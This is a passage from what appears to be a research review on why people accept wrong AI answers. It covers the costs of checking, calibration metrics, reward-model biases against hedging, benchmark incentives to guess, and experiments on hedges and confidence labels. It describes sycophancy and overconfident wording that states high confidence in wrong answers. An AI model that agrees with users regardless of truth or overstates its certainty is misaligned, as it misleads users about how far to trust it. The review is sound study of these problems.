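Warmth is another part of tone. *The Decision to Verify* gave 199 people six factual questions with answers from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 (released in 2025). Three of the answers were wrong. Some participants got a neutral version, and others got the same answers with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web or ask another chatbot. Participants agreed with the wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Since the facts were the same, the style must have made the difference. The experiment doesn't show why, and it may understate the effect of warmth, because participants rated even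 the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth.

### What language models add

Autopilots and engine alarms usually give one instruction at a time, which is right or wrong. A language model's answer may contain ten statements, nine of them true. Suppose a user picks two of the ten at random and checks them without error. There is a 20% chance that one of the two is the false statement. In the other 80% of cases both are true, and the user may reasonably feel surer about the other eight, including the false one.

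Language models also tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. This makes them much less useful as a second opinion than they appear. Suppose a user is 70% sure of a view and asks a model that agrees with correct views 95% of the time and with incorrect views 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the model's agreement should make the user only 73% sure. A user who assumes that the model agrees with incorrect views just 20% of the time would instead become 92% sure.

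*Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* argues that users make the effects of sycophancy worse by asking leading questions and stopping at the first coherent answer. It also cites formal models in which even mild sycophancy can lead an ideal reasoner to false certainty over repeated exchanges, including when the reasoner knows the chatbot may be sycophantic. If sycophancy has this effect on people, they should accept more errors when they state their opinion before asking than when they ask a neutral question.

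The third difference is breadth. An autopilot's record is a good guide to its next flight because the job stays much the same. Forty correct answers about grammar are little evidence that a chatbot knows local parking rules, but its tone is the same for both. Ibrahim and colleagues describe an "illusion of universal competence" and cite evidence that people struggle to predict a model's performance in one area from its successes in another. An experiment could test this by giving people a run of correct answers on one topic and then a wrong answer on an unrelated topic. If people judge a chatbot's reliability separately for each topic, the correct answers should not make them more likely to accept the wrong one.

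### When skipping a check is reasonable

Calling someone complacent implies that they should have looked more often, which requires a standard for how often to look. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often operators in a flight simulation should look at each task, and the penalty for other strategies. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constantly reliable automation monitored inefficiently at first but improved over time. This improvement is hard to reconcile with complacency, which should get worse as the automation keeps working.

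Ibrahim and colleagues describe similar reasoning for language models. People have limited time and mental capacity, so a shortcut may be worthwhile even if it occasionally produces errors. How much they rely on a model then depends on how accurate they think it is, how accurate they think they are, and what is at stake.

A simple model captures much of this. Let p be the perceived chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that a check would find the error, L the loss if the error goes through, and c the cost of checking. It is worth checking when

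p × d × L > c.

Suppose an undetected error would waste 60 minutes, and a 3-minute check finds 80% of errors. A user who thinks 10% of answers are wrong can expect a check to save an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × 60 = 4.8 minutes, which is more than the 3 minutes it takes. At a perceived error rate of 2%, the expected saving is only 0.96 minutes, so it makes sense to skip the check. Checking breaks even at a perceived error rate of 6.25%.

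The table shows how presentation can change the decision. The 10-minute log and the 1-minute account are invented figures.

| What the user sees | Perceived chance of error | Detection | Value of a check | Cost | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 10% | 80% | 4.8 min | 3 min | Yes |
| Same answer in a confident tone | 2% | 80% | 0.96 min | 3 min | No |
| Plain answer that can be checked only by reading a long log | 10% | 80% | 4.8 min | 10 min | No |
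| Confident answer with a short, true account of its source | 2% | 95% | 1.14 min | 1 min | Yes |

A confident tone discourages checking by making the user think an error is less likely (lower p), and a long log discourages it by making the check take more effort (higher c). An intelligible account can reduce that effort and make the check more likely to find an error (higher d), because it directs the user to the right thing to check. In the deadline case, the note that the date came from last year's notice would also have made the user think an error was more likely (higher p).

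Someone who never checks accepts every error, so their over-reliance rate is 100% however many answers are wrong. The model shows when this behaviour is sensible. If 2% of answers are wrong, checking 100 answers takes 300 minutes and saves only 96 minutes, so not checking is sensible. If 10% are wrong but the tone makes it feel like 2%, not checking is a mistake, because the same 300 minutes of work would save 480 minutes.

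Even a careful person can misjudge how often answers are wrong. When 10% of answers are wrong and a check catches 80% of errors, there is a 43% chance that ten checks in a row find nothing. A user who has had such a run may well stop checking, and then gets no new evidence until they lose an hour to an error.

d depends heavily on who checks and how. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, finds that gaps in knowledge contribute about as much to diagnostic errors as cognitive biases do, so the evidence does not support the view, common among medical writers, that quick intuition causes these errors and slower thinking would prevent them. A person who lacks the relevant knowledge may check carefully and still miss the error. In *The Decision to Verify*, consulting another AI source predicted higher accuracy, but ordinary web searching did not. Participants chose their own sources, so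 this difference may partly reflect the kinds of people who chose each one.

The model also does not specify whose losses count. When West Midlands Police passed on information about a football match that never took place, the error affected the safety advisory group and the club's supporters as well as the force. A person who counts only their own losses will check too little from everyone else's point of view. In an economic model by Mackowiak, people with limited attention may be unprepared for an improbable situation that calls for a response quite different from the usual one. Under some conditions in that model, society would be better off if people gave such events more thought.

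### Where the bias view and the effort view disagree

The effort view is that people skip checks that don't seem worth the effort. The bias view is that they also skip checks they would themselves consider worthwhile, because of habit, inattention or deference to the machine.

Raising the stakes should therefore have different effects depending on whether people weigh costs or act from habit. At a perceived error rate of 2%, increasing the loss from one hour to five makes a check worth 4.8 minutes, so a person who weighs costs should start checking, while a person acting from habit may not. Mosier and colleagues ran a similar test by making some pilots more accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more conscientious. A defender of the effort view could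 reply that the imposed accountability added little to what the pilots already stood to lose.

They also found that when pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This is harder to explain with the effort view, because someone who deliberately skips a check to save time should know that they skipped it.

If people skip checks because checking takes effort, they should check more when it is easier, a prediction that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested directly. In Skitka's scenarios, the contrary evidence took no effort to find, and the preference for the computer disappeared. In the flight simulator, students followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions even though the gauges were on the same screen. Effort could explain this apparent bias, because students had to look away from a constantly moving target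 to check the gauges. They were also working for course credit, so a wrong button press had little consequence for them.

The results of a second experiment in Skitka's report, with 144 students, are hard to explain with a simple attention theory. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect on commission errors, though a reminder should help people who have only stopped paying attention. Telling students that they must verify did not significantly help either. But students who were taught about over-reliance on such aids and the errors it causes followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The effort view can explain this if the lesson made errors seem more likely, while the one-word prompt changed neither the perceived risk nor the effort of checking.

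The effort view also predicts that people will check the answers that seem riskiest. *The Decision to Verify* found that checking depended mainly on the person, including their existing trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer. Some participants always checked and others never did. This counts against people weighing each answer separately, but it is compatible with each person having a fixed estimate of how often chatbots are wrong. The bonus was only £0.10 per question, so few participants had much reason to refine that estimate.

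Nearly every result so far can be made to fit the theory that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, because researchers did not measure how much effort or benefit participants expected. If researchers infer those expectations from behaviour, every skipped check will look reasonable. In a fair test, they would fix the payment for a right answer and the time a check takes, and ask participants to estimate the error rate before deciding whether to check. Partway through, they could announce that the error rate has risen from 2% to 10%. People who weigh effort against benefit should start checking at once, while people who skip checks out of habit will probably carry on as before.

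## Measurements of whether models' confidence matches their accuracy

A user who can check only some answers will sensibly start with the ones that sound doubtful. This works only if a model's wrong answers sound more doubtful than its right ones. Researchers test this by collecting a confidence figure for each of many answers and comparing the figures with how often the answers are right. The results depend partly on where the figures come from.

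### Four ways to obtain a model's confidence

A language model writes in small units called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × p(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

Measuring a model's confidence by the probabilities it assigns to possible answers works well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) took the probabilities that two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, gave to A, B, C and D, and rescaled them to add up to one. The method is less suited to longer answers because, as Kim and colleagues noted, the probability of a true answer is spread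 over its possible phrasings.

Another method is to ask the model to label its own answer true or false, as Steyvers and colleagues did with GPT-4o mini on trivia questions. They calculated confidence as the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". This measures the model's assessment of the answer's content, not its phrasing, but it still requires token probabilities, which companies increasingly withhold. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models never provided them and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

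Researchers can also ask a model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Any user can do this with any model, but the number depends on how they ask. Hsiao had models judge whether texts were faithful to their sources. Some prompts warned the model, "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations," and told it to argue both sides before answering. These additions reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%. When recent GPT models judged summaries, stated confidence was also more reliable than token probabilities on the more subjective questions, contrary to earlier advice.

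The last method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Kalai's birthday, answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in the autumn. Disagreement is a good sign of guessing, but agreement is weaker evidence of knowledge, because a model can repeat a mistake. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were repeated five times and fewer than 2% of the answers changed in each round, even though roughly a third of GPT-4o's answers were wrong.

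### Calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

expected calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 75 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 55 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05. Each group contains half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10.

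The result depends on where researchers draw the boundaries between groups, so many also report the Brier score. This is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a model that always states 50% scores 0.25.

Discrimination is a model's ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The common measure, called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model in the example has 130 right answers and 70 wrong ones, which make 9,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 3,375 pairs and the two tie in 4,350, so the score is (3,375 + 2,175) / 9,100, or 0.61.

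A model can have either property without the other. Both invented models below get 70 out of 100 questions right.

| Model | Confidence in the 70 right answers | Confidence in the 30 wrong answers | Expected calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 95% | 85% | 0.29 | 1.0 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. With model B, a user who knew to check every answer below 90% confidence would catch every error, but one who took the confidence scores literally would expect about 25 of the 30 wrong answers to be right.

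### Why wording can be surer than the model's own estimate

Models are fairly well calibrated after the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show why this stage favours calibration. If a model's probabilities were consistently too high for some class of text, scaling them down would improve its predictions, so training tends to correct them. In OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, calibration on multiple-choice questions is good after this stage and worse after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for preferred answers.

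Much of this reward comes from human ratings, often through a reward model, a program that learns to score answers as people would. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to emphatic ones, and −1.86 to hedged ones. Human raters similarly marked down hedged answers, but they had no preference for emphatic ones. Training on such scores therefore rewards a model more for dropping "I think" than for adding "certainly".

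Reward models also rate answers higher when they state high confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical answers, and the reward models rated the versions with higher scores above the others, whether the answer was good or bad. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also found a bias against hedging. Every reward model tested rated an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, and when the right answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. The paper also presents a correction that greatly reduces the bias.

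Tests add a different pressure. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with a 30% chance of being right is worth 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a chance p of being right then expects

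p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so answering at 80% confidence loses one point on average.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows that models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini got 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%, so a ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong.

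Test scoring explains guessing better than it explains confident wording. On a multiple-choice test, "probably B" can earn the same mark as "B", so the pressure to leave out "probably" must come mostly from elsewhere, and the ratings are the more likely source.

### Results for models up to 2025

Sun and colleagues gave five models, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o1, newly generated yes-or-no questions that required reasoning. All five overestimated their accuracy, by about 20 percentage points for o1 and 60 for GPT-3.5. Their average confidence was similar even though their accuracy differed widely. People who answered a sample of the same questions got 66% right and estimated 70%.

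Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which Cash and colleagues asked people and chatbots to estimate their scores before and after a task. People who had done worse than they predicted usually lowered their estimates afterwards, but the chatbots did not. In a game of identifying sketches, a version of Google's Gemini predicted that it would get about 10 out of 20 right, got fewer than one right on average, and then estimated that it had got 14.4.

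### Has the gap narrowed in 2026?

Leading models' confidence has matched their accuracy on some kinds of question, but the evidence is scattered because developers seldom publish the figures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) examined technical reports and system cards (the safety and performance reports that companies publish with new models) for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none reported calibration. The paper describes this as an illustration rather than a complete survey.

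Outside researchers have found some clear improvements in calibration. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard expert questions. On the original test, the calibration error was 55% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 40% for its successor, Opus 4.6. On the corrected test, the figures were 46% and 32%. The faulty items had therefore exaggerated both models' overconfidence, but the newer model was better calibrated on both versions. Opus 4.6 was also 8 points more accurate than Opus 4.5 on the corrected test, so part of the improvement probably came from answering more questions correctly.

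*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable without seeing a particular place or object. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was among Google's newest models. One volunteer is too few to show that models now match people. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

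*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports a larger change. Most models in its June group were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. In the July group, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. But the two groups contained different models. The 29-point gap was for Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model, so the comparison does not show a month's progress by any one developer.

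Models that are well calibrated on one kind of question may be poorly calibrated on another. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had calibration errors of 0.033 and 0.022 on multiple-choice questions about scientific mechanisms. On judging whether future scientific advances were feasible, every model had an error between 0.16 and 0.31. *SciPredict* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy in predicting the results of experiments, while human experts' confidence was a good guide to their own.

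GPT-5.6 Sol, which was well calibrated on portraits, did much worse on financial documents. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked leading models from six companies 41 questions about a set of invented financial records, three times each. In one condition, the models had only the relevant documents, and in the other they had to search the full set. When GPT-5.6 Sol searched the full set, it gave 26 wrong answers, 22 of them with confidence of 90% or more. Fable 5 was better calibrated. Its answers at 90% confidence or above averaged 93.5% confidence and were right 88.9% of the time, and only one of its six answers below 60% confidence was right.

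Across all six models, 72% of wrong answers in the full set came with confidence of at least 80%. The automatic grader had marked some right answers wrong because of their format, and a provisional regrading lowers the share to about 50%. Sánchez treats neither figure as exact, but both include many confident errors.

The gap was much wider in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After the researchers excluded unclear and already solved problems, 87 remained. The model's average estimate of its chance of success was 61.7%, but it settled nine of them, or 10.3%. The expected calibration error was 0.513.

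Its discrimination was much better, at 0.714. It settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the ratings to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve. The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because selecting the problems with the highest estimates tends to favor overestimates. The model also made these forecasts before attempting the problems, which is a different task from judging a finished answer.

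### Why better accuracy can hide the problem

Sánchez also gave models a simpler test, in which they read values from images of charts. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the two tests.

| Task | Average stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | 97.9% | 97.1% | 0.8 points |
| Questions with only the relevant documents | 98.5% | 82.9% | 15.6 points |

The model's confidence was about 98% on both tests, and only its accuracy changed. It looks almost perfectly calibrated on the charts alone, mostly because those questions were easy for it.

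As a model improves, its calibration error can fall even if its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model states 98% confidence in every answer, and its accuracy rises from 83% to 97%. Its expected calibration error falls from 0.15 to 0.01, but its discrimination stays at 0.5, which is no better than chance. It still states 98% confidence in every wrong answer, and users who rarely encounter errors have less reason to keep checking for them.

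A model that knows more is not necessarily better at declining to answer when it doesn't know. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall on a test called AA-Omniscience, but 15th on a measure of how often models admit ignorance instead of giving a wrong answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a similar result. Without access to outside sources, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

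## Experiments that vary how confident the AI seems

People who use a language model seldom see the probability it assigns to an answer. They judge how sure it is from its wording, and perhaps from a label or colour. If the wording is equally firm for right and wrong answers, good calibration doesn't help them. Researchers have tested how much these impressions matter by presenting similar answers with different degrees of confidence and recording which ones people accept. They have also measured how confident people think an AI is when it gives no indication of its confidence.

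### Confidence that nobody expressed

People tend to think an AI is surer of its choices than a person who behaves identically. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, ran seven experiments, each with 52 to 113 participants after exclusions, and published their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. In the basic version, participants looked at two patches of visual noise and picked the one that contained a faint striped pattern. They then watched another agent do the same task and rated how confident it seemed in each choice, from 0 to 100. The agent was presented as either another person or a robot, but the same statistical model generated the choices and response times of both.

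| Experiment | Task and description of the AI | Rated confidence of the AI | Rated confidence of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Striped pattern; robot with human-like timing | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| 2 | Striped pattern; robot with fast, regular timing | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| 3 | Striped pattern; "computer algorithm", no picture | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| 4 | Which of two countries has more (or fewer) people; algorithm | 63.2 | 59.1 |
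| 6 | Which emotion a face shows; algorithm | 69.9 | 70.3 |

The difference disappeared for emotions, where people may not expect a machine to do better than a person. In the seventh experiment, Colombatto and Fleming tested whether beliefs about accuracy caused the difference. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 54% of the time and the other 79%. Both then performed at 65%, but participants still rated the one that had been more accurate as more confident (58.9 versus 55.1). Beliefs about accuracy therefore affect perceived confidence, but the difference was under four points, so other causes may also contribute.

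The fifth experiment looked at behaviour. Participants made their own choice, saw advice from a person or an algorithm, and could then change their minds. They switched in about 30% of disagreements, and did so more often when the advice came from the algorithm. (The averages printed for the two advisors are hard to reconcile with that overall rate, so the size of the difference is unclear.)

Participants also rated quick choices as more confident, and speed affected their ratings slightly more when the agent was a robot. If the same is true of chatbots, an instant reply may seem more confident than a slow one with the same wording.

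In the experiments with the striped patterns, the robot's advantage was largest at the start and shrank as participants watched more choices. This is mildly encouraging, but participants regularly received feedback on how close their ratings were to the agent's actual confidence, and chatbot users get no comparable feedback.

### What readers can tell from an ordinary explanation

Language models usually explain their answers, and Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people can use those explanations to spot weak answers. The study involved 301 people in the United States and three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini). Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some participants had multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, most of whom could not have answered them alone.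 Others had trivia questions, which the researchers told them not to look up.

The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities. Their "calibration gap" is the difference between the readers' calibration and the model's. Their "discrimination gap" is the same difference in discrimination, where a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column of the table gives the readers' results when the explanation's wording matched the model's confidence.

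| Model | Measure | Model's internal confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | Discrimination | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2 | Discrimination | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
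| GPT-4o mini | Discrimination | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, readers did only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o mini had a tiny calibration gap (0.024) but the largest discrimination gap of the three models (0.188). Readers' confidence was nearly as well calibrated as the model's, but, like Ana with her system, they had little idea which particular answers to doubt.

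In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations at three lengths and three levels of confidence. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but slightly worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their discrimination averaged 0.54 with the long versions and 0.57 with the briefest.

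The confidence phrases also had a strong effect, which suggested a remedy. If a model wrote "I am not sure" only when its internal confidence was low, readers' confidence should follow the model's more closely. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit by reanalyzing only the ratings from the second experiment where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. Both measures improved for all three models.

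No participant used a system that worked this way, and the researchers chose the cut-offs for "low" and "high" confidence using the same data on which they measured the improvement. Choosing the cut-offs this way probably exaggerates the improvement but doesn't account for all of it. For GPT-3.5, discrimination averaged 0.649 across all the cut-offs they tried, still well above the 0.589 for ordinary explanations.

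A bigger worry is that the explanations differed in more than tone. The researchers produced the low-confidence versions by asking the model to explain why it was unsure, so it gave reasons for doubt. In an example about two colliding carts, the model ended its short low-confidence explanation by calling a different option correct. A reader who lost confidence after that was responding to the contradiction as well as the hedging.

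### Changing only the opening words

The experiment by Kim and colleagues avoids this difficulty because it changed only the first few words of an answer. The medical answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. One group of participants saw half of the answers open with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and another group saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". All participants could search the web. The table shows estimated averages for each group. In the group without AI, "agreement" means that participants happened to give the same answer as the AI.

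| Group | Participants | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers, no hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI answers, first-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer more accurately, and both effects were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges changed both in the same direction, but the differences could be due to chance. People with no AI did best. About 93% of them reported basing their answers on their own web searches, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged AI answers. The AI was wrong half the time, and people used it in place of searches that would have served them better.

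Participants' comments may explain why the first-person version worked better. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of those who saw "I'm not sure" mentioned the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal hedges. The second group more often mentioned conflicting sources or a hard question. Readers who think the question is hard for everyone may still see the AI's guess as the best one available.

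A company might nevertheless prefer the weaker, impersonal hedge, because people were less willing to use the system with the first-person hedge, which protected them best from over-reliance. On a five-point scale of willingness to use the system, the first-person group averaged 2.91, the group without hedges 3.25 and the impersonal group 3.36.

### The cost in rejected right answers

The hedges in this experiment were unrelated to the AI's accuracy, so they discouraged people from accepting right answers as well as wrong ones. Kim and colleagues separated the two effects in an exploratory analysis. On a yes-or-no question, a participant who answers wrong when the AI is right has rejected its answer, so participants' accuracy converts directly into rates of under-reliance and over-reliance.

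| Type of hedge | Right answers rejected: plain | Right answers rejected: hedged | Wrong answers accepted: plain | Wrong answers accepted: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 7.8% | 10.8% | 56.4% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal | 5.2% | 16.9% | 67.2% | 52.0% |

The impersonal hedge prevented 15.2 errors for every 100 wrong answers that carried it, and cost 11.7 correct decisions for every 100 right answers. In the experiment, where half of the AI's answers were wrong, that was a modest gain. With a more accurate system it would be a loss. Write q for the chance that a particular answer is right, G for the gain when it is wrong and C for the cost when it is right. Adding a hedge improves the reader's expected accuracy only if

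(1 − q) × G > q × C, which means q < G / (G + C).

The threshold for the impersonal hedge is 15.2 / 26.9, or 57%. The first-person hedge led readers to reject fewer right answers, so its threshold is higher, at 8.4 / 11.4, or 74%. If a system is right 90% of the time and puts the impersonal hedge on every answer, then out of every 100 answers, readers avoid about 1.5 errors and make about 10.5 new ones by rejecting good advice. A blanket warning at the bottom of the screen has the same weakness if people read it.

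These thresholds are rough because the estimates behind them come from eight questions and the calculation treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. For a drug interaction, where accepting a false reassurance could be far worse than an unnecessary call to a pharmacist, it would make sense to hedge even answers that are much more likely to be right.

The calculation may also overstate the harm of hedging. When the AI was right and did not hedge, people who saw hedges on other answers accepted its answer 92% to 95% of the time, compared with 88.5% for people who saw no hedges. One possible reason is that an unhedged answer looks more reliable when people know the system sometimes hedges. Averaged over hedged and unhedged answers, neither hedging group did worse than the group without hedges when the AI was right.

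Expressions of doubt make people less likely to accept an AI's answers, whether the answers are right or wrong. They are useful when the system attaches them mostly to its wrong answers, which depends on how well the model distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Labels that match the answer and labels that contradict it

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, compared confidence labels that matched the quality of the advice with labels that contradicted it. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a suggestion supposedly from an AI, labelled highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could then change their answer. A script, not a real AI, supplied the suggestions. Exactly half of them were correct, compared with 26% of the answers people gave on their own in a pilot study.

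On eight puzzles, the label matched the advice, with high confidence for right advice and low confidence for wrong advice. On seven it was reversed, and on the other five it was "moderately confident". Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between first and final answers on the matching puzzles (95% confidence interval 18 to 23), and by 2 points on the reversed ones (0 to 4).

The "calibrated" labels in this experiment practically revealed which suggestions were wrong, since high-confidence suggestions were always right and low-confidence ones were always wrong. Real calibration is much less informative, because even a well-calibrated model gets some of its confident answers wrong. The experiment therefore isn't quite a comparison between a calibrated AI and a miscalibrated one.

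Every participant also saw both kinds of label mixed together in one session, so they could not tell which labels to believe. The result is consistent with people following confident advice and ignoring hesitant advice, which helps on the eight matching puzzles and hurts on the seven reversed ones.

Fregosi and colleagues calculated an index that is above 1 when people who started with a wrong answer reject right advice more often than they accept it. The index was 0.54 on the matching puzzles, where right advice had a high-confidence label, and 6.29 on the reversed puzzles, where it had a low-confidence label. People who started with a wrong answer therefore usually accepted right advice when the AI seemed confident and rejected it when the AI seemed unsure.

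Confident wrong advice did less damage. A similar index, for how often people who started with a right answer gave it up, rose from 0.14 to 0.46. That is a large relative increase, but most of these people still kept their answer. People who can already solve a hard puzzle may be unusually good at resisting bad advice, so this result shouldn't reassure anyone about users who don't know the answer.

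The design has other weaknesses. The matching and reversed labels appeared on different puzzles, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the result. All participants also got the puzzles in the same order. The first three contained no wrong advice or reversed labels, because the researchers wanted to avoid early distrust, and this may have made participants more willing to believe later labels.

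Participants also rated how useful each suggestion was, on a four-point scale. Suggestions labeled high-confidence averaged 2.48, and those labeled low-confidence averaged 1.87. Whether the label matched the advice made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). Developers who tune a product on ratings like these will mainly learn to make it sound confident.

Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge contrary evidence from Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, who found in 2022 that making an AI appear more confident than it is can sometimes improve people's decisions, because people do not use probabilities very well. This finding may be compatible with the result for reversed labels. A system that exaggerates, by turning 70% into 90% and 30% into 10%, is badly calibrated, but its good answers still look better than its bad ones, whereas the reversed labels made good advice look worse than bad advice.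 If this explanation is right, discrimination matters more than calibration when people decide what to accept.

### Warnings that lead to a second look

Doubting an answer helps readers only if they can then do something better than accept it. In the multiple-choice part of their study, Steyvers and colleagues also asked participants to answer the questions themselves after reading the model's explanation. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants recognise doubtful answers but did not improve their own. They had no expertise and nothing to consult, so they could do little more than guess when the wording signalled doubt.

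Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, studied a task with answers that were easy to check. In their first experiment, 90 people chose cars for an imaginary delivery business, picking the one in each pair with more cargo space relative to its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and the others used a search tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in prose without links. The first four pairs were easy for the model. The fifth included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

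People who used the AI tool took about half as long as people who used ordinary search (an estimated 1.6 minutes per pair, compared with 3.4) and did equally well on the easy pairs. On the last pair, 47% of the AI tool users chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search users.

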